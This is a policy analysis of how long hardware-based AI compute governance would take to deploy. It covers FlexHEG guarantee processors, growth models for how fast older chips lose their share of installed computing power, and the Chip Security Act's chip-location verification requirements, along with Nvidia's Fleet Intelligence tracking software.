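The dates in the table also assume that chipmakers start work now. Petrie and Aarne count from when the manufacturer begins actively working on the feature, so each month of delay makes both dates a month later. The estimate does not include the time governments would need to agree on rules and on a design they all trust.

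*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how much countries would have to agree on. They might review an existing security chip, design a new one together, or have rival blocs each supply a processor and compare the outputs. Inspectors would also have to watch production. If they tested one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

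Chipmakers have little commercial reason to start work on these guarantees early. Petrie and Aarne suggest that AI developers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, or 5% if regulation required it. But a delay could cost a chipmaker more than the added parts, since a three-month delay reduces the relative performance of an Nvidia rival's chip by about a fifth. Few companies would risk that for a feature their customers had not asked for, so chipmakers probably won't start without a law, a government contract or a condition on exports.

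### How growth makes older chips less important

Older chips lose their importance mainly because companies install so many new ones. Suppose that from a certain day every new accelerator has the feature, and that total installed computing power grows by a factor of g each year. If the total on that day is 1, it is gᵗ after t years, while the older chips still provide 1. Their share is therefore:

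Share without the feature = 1 / gᵗ = g⁻ᵗ

The table's fast case uses the newest growth figure, 2.6 times in a year, from a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Growth was faster in 2025, when the world's stock of AI computing power tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The slow case assumes that spending on AI chips stops growing. The stock would still increase, because companies would keep buying chips and, as Epoch notes, AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Under those assumptions, starting from today's growth, the stock would grow by an average of about 1.5 times a year over the next five years.

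| Years after every new chip has the feature | Share without it, fast case (g = 2.6) | Share without it, slow case (g = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 67% |
| 2 | 15% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |
| 4 | 2% | 20% |
| 5 | 1% | 13% |

In the fast case, the older chips' share falls to 10% after 2.4 years and to 4% after 3.4 years. In the slow case, reaching those shares takes 5.7 and 7.9 years. Adding 1 to 4 years for the design changes gives a total of 3.4 to 7.4 years with fast growth and 6.7 to 11.9 years with slow growth. Petrie and Aarne's estimate is therefore reasonable if the present boom continues, but much too short if it ends soon. They note that slower growth would lengthen the wait, and that AI's demand for electricity could slow growth after 2030.

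Growth in the computing power added each quarter has already fallen from its peak. Epoch AI estimates that these additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Rubin's first sales.

The result also depends on how one measures computing power. Epoch's growth figure of 2.6 times counts 8-bit arithmetic. Its index of capacity for running AI agents, which also accounts for memory and links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in the same year. At that rate, older chips would fall to 10% of the total in 1.5 years. The wait could therefore be shorter if the concern is large numbers of AI agents rather than raw arithmetic.

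The formula optimistically assumes that every new chip has the feature from the first day. Nvidia kept selling Volta after Ampere appeared, and Volta's total computing power rose by about another 40%. Growth alone would have reduced the older chips to about 9% of the total by early 2023, but Epoch found that Volta made up 11%. A legal deadline for selling chips without the feature would prevent such continued sales, but buyers might stock up on older chips beforehand.

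Some manufacturers might never add the feature. If a fraction f of new computing power lacks it, the share without it becomes:

f + (1 − f) / gᵗ

With f at 10% and g at 2.6, the share after three years is 15% instead of 6%, and it never falls below 10%. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in China, including chips China makes itself. If China ignored a requirement, it could therefore leave a gap of about that size.

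Epoch assumes that a new chip starts running in a data centre one or two quarters after it is sold, so counting chips when they are sold makes replacement look three to six months faster than it is.

### The older chips still exist

Older chips can make up a small share of the total and still have a lot of computing power. Volta's share of Nvidia's total computing power fell from 93% in mid-2020 to 2% at the end of 2024 because the computing power of other chips grew so much. Epoch estimates that the Volta chips still in existence had slightly more computing power at the end of that period than at the start.

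The same would happen to today's accelerators. Epoch estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, Nvidia's main Hopper-generation GPU, by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.6 times in a year, it would reach about 52 million. If it kept growing at that rate and every chip sold from then on had the feature, those 52 million would be only 6% of the total three years later. But they would have about 30 times the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, which Epoch estimates was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s.

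Waiting makes this problem larger. If the feature reached new chips two years later and growth continued, the stock of older chips would equal about 350 million H100s. Its share would then decline at the same rate as without the delay, but there would be almost seven times as much computing power to track.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. Owners would register their chips, and inspectors would visit at random to check that nobody had gathered them into a large unregistered cluster. Manufacturers could recall and retrofit some chips. A census could cover most of the stock fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of it in large data centres. But Aarne and Petrie concede that nobody could conclusively rule out a secret government data centre.

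How much the remaining chips matter depends on the danger. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability each year, so old chips can eventually train models that once needed the newest ones. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same advances help those with more computing power, who will stay ahead and can use their stronger models for defence. This is a good answer if the main concern is the most capable model in the world, but a weaker one for dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, because defenders may not be able to turn a lead in AI into protection quickly enough.

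### Other estimates of the lead time

An earlier estimate comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The report proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where necessary, a valid operating licence. The report estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work.

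*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the same range for research and development and adds four years for the feature to become widespread enough.

| Estimate | Development | Spread | Total | End date if work began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 1.5 to 4 years | Not part of the 1.5 to 4 years | | June 2028 to December 2030, for development only |
| Petrie and Aarne | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years | August 2030 to October 2034 |
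| Ansari | 1.5 to 4 years | 4 years | 5.5 to 8 years | June 2032 to December 2034 |

The upper limits of 7.9 and 8 years do not independently confirm each other. Ansari takes both his figures from the CNAS report, and Aarne was an author of that report and the FlexHEG ones. The three estimates are closer to one group's judgement, revised once with Epoch's data, than to three separate studies.

CNAS argued that existing AI chips already had much of what its security module needed. A full FlexHEG system would also have to interpret and check the computations of many accelerators at once, so the 18-month estimate for the CNAS module doesn't carry over to FlexHEG.

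New number formats, such as the low-precision ones that let accelerators do more arithmetic per second, offer a rough comparison. Epoch AI found that in past cycles these formats took three to four years to become widely adopted. That is similar to the estimates for replacing older chips, but developers choose a number format because it helps them, and they may have no such reason to adopt a guarantee processor.

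Hardware that sits outside the accelerator might take less time to deploy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes is to install narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centres. Like a FlexHEG retrofit, this would avoid the wait for older chips to go out of use, since technicians could add the hardware to accelerators already in use. However, they would have to reach a huge number of machines, and the hardware would have to work with many kinds of chip.

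CNAS suggested starting with whatever is ready. Firmware updates could first add a simple operating licence to exported chips. Tamper-evident hardware would follow, then chips hardened enough to need fewer inspections. This would give a government some protection years before the full system was ready, and a narrow requirement such as location checks might never need the later stages.

### The goal of deployment by 2027

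Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI development after 2030 might still use the same hardware.

The built-in version will almost certainly miss that date. On the illustrative schedule, an accelerator would have had to tape out by October 2026 to enter service by December 2027, or by June 2026 to reach full volume by then. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that on-chip metering, the category in which he places FlexHEG, still needed research and development and had no working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, but it is far from a complete guarantee processor in a secure enclosure.

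A retrofit or firmware version had a better chance. If a well-funded project had begun when the report came out in April 2025 and integration had been easy, it would have taken 2 to 4 years, finishing between April 2027 and April 2029. A limited firmware or software version could still appear in 2027, but it would lack much of the security that distinguishes FlexHEG from simpler proposals.

The development work is small compared with designing a leading-edge accelerator. Petrie and Aarne budget $10 million to $100 million for an outside project to build a working version, and their estimates for its four parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. Getting the necessary cooperation from the companies that design the accelerators or run the data centres is harder, and an outside project can't buy it with a larger budget.

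Missing Petrie and Aarne's 2027 deadline would do the most harm if the data-centre boom ended around the time they expected, and less if it continued. If total computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 each year, all the chips installed by the end of 2027 would make up only 6% of it at the end of 2030. If growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 each year, they would still make up 30%.

### Whether faster design or more custom chips would help

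Faster design would shorten only part of the wait. If changing the designs takes three years and replacing the older chips takes another three, halving the 16 months from architecture definition to tape-out would save eight months, or 11% of the six years. AI tools may eventually save that much, but the known saving from AI on Jalapeño was only weeks. Engineers would also still need time to attack the new security hardware and fix any flaws they find.

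More frequent designs could also shorten the wait to add a new feature. A feature that is ready just after a company fixes its next architecture has to wait for the following one. If a company starts a new architecture every two years, the average wait is 12 months. At Meta's planned pace of a chip every six months, it would be three months. Meta might also be able to add a guarantee processor as a separate chiplet and leave its compute chiplets largely unchanged.

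But as custom chips spread, more companies have to make the change. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's chips accounted for over 60% of AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. Google's share is growing quickly. The computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Suppose Nvidia adds the feature to all its new chips at once, but the companies behind the other 40% of new computing power take two years longer. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, 49% of it still lacks the feature when those companies add it. That share takes 3.7 years from Nvidia's change to fall to 10%, instead of 2.4 years if everyone had acted together.

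Google and Meta mostly own the data centres that house their custom accelerators, which helps governance because one company can often change the chip, its firmware and the network around it. A census of those chips would also involve few owners. But having many separate designs would probably lengthen the overall wait, because each needs its own integration and testing.

A shared component could limit the extra work. Petrie and Aarne propose an open-source guarantee processor that companies could put in a network card, on a circuit board or in a chiplet. They estimate that designing it would take 10 to 40 person-years. Each company would still have to connect and test the processor, but would not have to design it.

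## The Chip Security Act and features already on chips

A government that only wants to know roughly where a chip is may not have to wait for a new chip design. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies that export advanced AI chips to use some method of detecting whether smugglers have taken the chips to China or another restricted country. This goal is far narrower than FlexHEG's, which is to check what chips are computing. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already have the main feature that one location-checking method needs, so companies might be able to comply within months.

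### The smuggling problem and the bill's status

US export rules forbid the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, but some get there through other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China over three months. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that a shell company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at a time.

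In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of such diversion. On 3 December 2026, by then back as Nvidia's chief executive, he acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reports that by mid-July the Senate's version was set to include it.

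Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December. Faisal relays a Bloomberg report that the full defence bill could come out that week. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, which still needed a vote in Congress and the president's signature. The most detailed recent draft is an amendment that Huizenga offered in June 2026, but the final wording may differ.

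### How the requirement changed between drafts

The first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Within a year, the department also had to assess what other mechanisms chips should have, including ways to verify a chip's workload and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. If the Secretary of Commerce judged any further mechanism appropriate, the Secretary had to require it within another two years.

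Later drafts gave companies more time and more ways to comply. A July draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), accepted audits and company certifications as well as location checks. By late August, another draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) had extended the deadline from 180 days to a year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the version the committee passed in March 2026 with the original. The committee's version kept the one-year deadline, allowed two years for the assessment instead of one, and changed "shall" to "may" for the enhanced mechanisms that could follow. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry caused the longer deadlines, which is plausible but unproven.

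Huizenga's June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), has the same main deadlines. The first requirement is for a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the product. A company could satisfy this with any of the following, if the Secretary agreed:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
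- regular statements from a US company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- location checks using signals between the chip and a trusted server
- another method that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The first two options need no change to the chip, so calling the bill a location-tracking mandate is no longer quite accurate. These options are also easier to evade. Rehman objects that the bill asks for periodic rather than random inspections, so an owner who knows the date could prepare. The criticism is reasonable, but the Secretary could still write a rule requiring inspections at short notice.

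The June draft also does less to prepare for mechanisms like FlexHEG. Its list of methods to assess no longer mentions workload checks or changes to stolen chips, though a general clause lets the Secretary study other methods. The draft also says that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, or a kill switch. This wording removes any duty to require hardware changes but does not clearly forbid the Secretary from requiring them. A department that tried to require them would face a strong argument that Congress had not intended it.

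### The deadlines beside a chip design cycle

The table assumes that the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026. The last column shows a new chip's progress on the illustrative schedule if architecture definition starts that day.

| Months after enactment | Date | May 2025 bill | June 2026 draft | New chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | December 2026 | Enactment | Enactment | Architecture definition begins |
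| 6 | June 2027 | Location verification required | | RTL and verification |
| 7 | July 2027 | | Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | RTL and verification |
| 9 | September 2027 | | Proposed rules | RTL and verification |
| 12 | December 2027 | Assessment of further mechanisms | First mechanism required, final rule | Physical design begins |
| 16 | April 2028 | | | Tape-out |
| 24 | December 2028 | | First assessment of enhancements | Bring-up ends |
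| 30 | June 2029 | | | First deployment |
| 36 | December 2029 | Further mechanisms required | | In full volume since October |
| 48 | December 2030 | | Enhanced mechanisms, if the Secretary requires them | |

If the first requirement needs new silicon, neither 180 days nor a year is enough time to meet it. After a year, the company would still be four months from tape-out and 18 months from first deployment, so the extra six months would make almost no difference.

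Even the two years allowed for enhanced mechanisms are short by this standard. If a chipmaker waited for the assessment in December 2028 before starting to define the architecture, it would first deploy the new chip in June 2031, six months after the deadline. It could meet the deadline by starting before the assessment, or by adding a part to the circuit board instead of changing the main die.

These dates are upper limits, and the Secretary could act sooner. But the process could last longer than the four years Rehman gives as the worst case, because the June draft requires another assessment every year for three more years. If the last assessment, in December 2031, recommended a new mechanism, the Secretary would have until December 2033 to require it.

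The requirement would apply when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. If the rule took effect in December 2027, chips exported before then would not need a mechanism unless they were later re-exported or transferred.

### How delay-based location verification works

The method that has attracted the most attention relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, contacts the chip and measures how long it takes to answer. The chip must also prove its identity, or another machine could answer in its place. It does this with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. The check then has five steps:

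1. The landmark server picks a new random number, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip uses its secret key to compute a digital signature for that number.
3. The chip sends the signature back, and the server stops the timer.
4. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key, which can confirm a signature but not create one. A valid signature shows that the reply came from a holder of the secret key. Because the number was new, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
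5. The server converts the response time into a maximum distance.

If t is the response time and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the distance d to the chip satisfies:

d ≤ c × t / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal has to travel both ways.

Suppose an exporter has sold GPUs to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and there is a landmark server in the same city. Signals travel at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a GPU that replies in 10 milliseconds can be at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and Shenzhen is about 2,500, so the GPU cannot be in either place.

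Light travels through glass fibre at only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 kilometres. But a careful inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, because a smuggler might send the signal partly by radio, which travels through air almost that fast.

Smugglers can't make a distant chip look closer by passing its messages through a computer in Malaysia. The random number would still have to travel to the chip in China and the signature back, so the extra computer could only add delay. This is a major advantage over satellite positioning, because a nearby transmitter can imitate GPS signals. GPS signals are also too weak to get through data-centre walls.

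### What a response time cannot show

A quick reply rules out distant places, but a slow one does not prove that a chip has moved. If the GPU in Kuala Lumpur took 30 milliseconds to reply, the limit on its distance from the server would be 4,500 kilometres, which would include much of China. The GPU could still be across the street from the server on a congested network. Every millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the limit, including time the chip spends computing the signature. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply. It can also subtract the time the chip needs to sign, but only if an attacker can't make the chip sign faster.

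The method works less well near a restricted country. Hanoi is within 150 kilometres of the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply to a local server in less than one millisecond to show that it isn't in China. Signing the reply alone could take longer. Several servers could narrow down the chip's location, but each would still need a quick reply.

If a chip doesn't reply, it may be in China, broken or switched off. An inspector would have to follow up, and the rules would have to set a deadline for that. The March version of the bill required the final rule to make companies report chips that fail a check, with reasonable time for repairs. Under the June draft, the rule "may" include such reporting but doesn't have to. If the rule left it out, a smuggler could avoid the check by disconnecting the chip, and the government might never find out.

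An attacker who extracted the key could put it in another computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would then pass the check while the real GPU ran in China. The method's security therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key. That protection is probably enough to stop a shell company that relabels boxes, but a well-equipped government laboratory might defeat it.

Finally, a location check can't show who is using a chip or why. A Chinese company could rent the GPUs in Kuala Lumpur over the internet, and the GPUs' replies to the check would look the same. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two bills that would join the Chip Security Act in the defence bill, addresses such remote use.

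### Whether the chips need new silicon

According to Transformer, critics of the original 180-day deadline argued that major architectural changes to a chip take two to three years. That estimate fits the illustrative schedule, so the deadline would be too short if location verification needed a new circuit on the die.

James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told Transformer that it does not. Petrie, who also worked on FlexHEG, pointed out that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. Developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100, using servers that Google rents out. If the key and the signing function exist, the remaining work is mainly to write and test firmware, distribute it and run the landmark servers. An IAPS estimate suggests this could take as little as six months.

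The costs look small too. IAPS researchers think the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. They also estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is less than half the price of one 2-nanometre mask set, and using existing cloud servers could reduce the cost.

The bill's text supports Petrie's position. Both the May 2025 and June 2026 versions limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. A technique that needed a new die would not meet that condition, so the objection about architectural changes applies mainly to later, stronger mechanisms.

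Even so, 180 days would have been a tight deadline. It is almost exactly the six months that IAPS gives as a possible minimum, so any setback would have made companies late. Petrie and Aarne allowed much longer for FlexHEG firmware, but that firmware would have to do far more than sign a random number. A year seems achievable for a location check on chips that already have the key.

However, the June draft may give companies less than a year in practice. The department has 210 days to report which mechanisms it plans to propose, which leaves 155 days, or about five months, before the requirement begins. The proposed rules are due only 95 days before the requirement begins. If the department used all its time and companies waited for the report, the companies would have slightly less than the six months that IAPS considers possible. They would probably have to start work while the rules were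 still uncertain, unless they chose audits instead.

The evidence about built-in keys concerns Nvidia's modern GPUs, but the bill would cover advanced data-centre chips from any company, including older ones. A chip without a suitable key would need an audit, an added device or a new design. If the government wanted keys that could survive an attack by a state laboratory, existing chips might not be good enough, and the two to three years would matter again. The dispute about deadlines is therefore partly about how determined an attacker the mechanism has to withstand.

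### What the industry says is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has opposed the bill since at least July 2025. It and other trade groups then asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's position. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives responded to discussion of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it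 to confirm his account.

Foster wants the bill to pass, and the quotation is a recollection of private talks, so it is weak evidence by itself. But the association's members have a commercial interest in avoiding the requirement. Both statements could be true, because the association represents many companies, and some of their chips may lack features that Nvidia's have. "Potentially infeasible" is also cautious wording, and it could refer to reliably checking every exported chip rather than to signing a message on one GPU.

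The phrase fits the bill as a whole less well, because the version the committee passed in March already accepted on-site audits. Auditing every customer would be expensive and slow, but audits are not a new technology. Some companies also disagree with the association. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter from several that endorsed the bill and rejected the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad.

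The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate objection, warning that required location features could compromise the systems that use them. Any new firmware can contain bugs, so this is a real risk and a good reason not to rush the testing. But a chip can sign a random number without revealing its data or accepting a command to shut down. The June draft also states that it does not direct the Secretary to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

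Foreign customers may still distrust the feature, whatever its design, which could hurt sales but would not affect how long the feature takes to build. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after the bill appeared, and Nvidia replied that they contained no kill switches or backdoors. A buyer worried about American surveillance might prefer a Chinese chip such as Huawei's, though these are less powerful and China makes far fewer of them.

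### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia has meanwhile begun to track chips with software. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to assess whether the chips are where they should be.

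At first customers could choose whether to use it. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require all neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence.

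Fleet Intelligence is better evidence of feasibility than Foster's recollection. It measures communication delays on GPUs that Nvidia has already sold, so at least a basic location check doesn't require new chips. Nvidia went from announcing the tool to requiring it for one group of customers in about a year, which is as long as the June draft allows. Nvidia's commercial decisions and pressure from Congress probably affected that timing more than the engineering did, so the technical work may have taken less time.

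The software is still a long way from covering every exported chip. Even if each monitored GPU were as powerful as three H100s, 100,000 of them would provide only 1.5% of the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The new requirement will increase the number of monitored GPUs, but it applies to neoclouds, not every foreign buyer. It doesn't cover custom accelerators from other companies, and a shell company that buys servers through a distributor could also fall outside it.

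Nvidia's software also depends on the owner's cooperation. Someone who has smuggled a server into China can leave it off, and the missing data will help only if Nvidia expected data from that server and investigates. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. A law could require missing chips to be reported, penalize tampering and apply the same rules to Nvidia's competitors.
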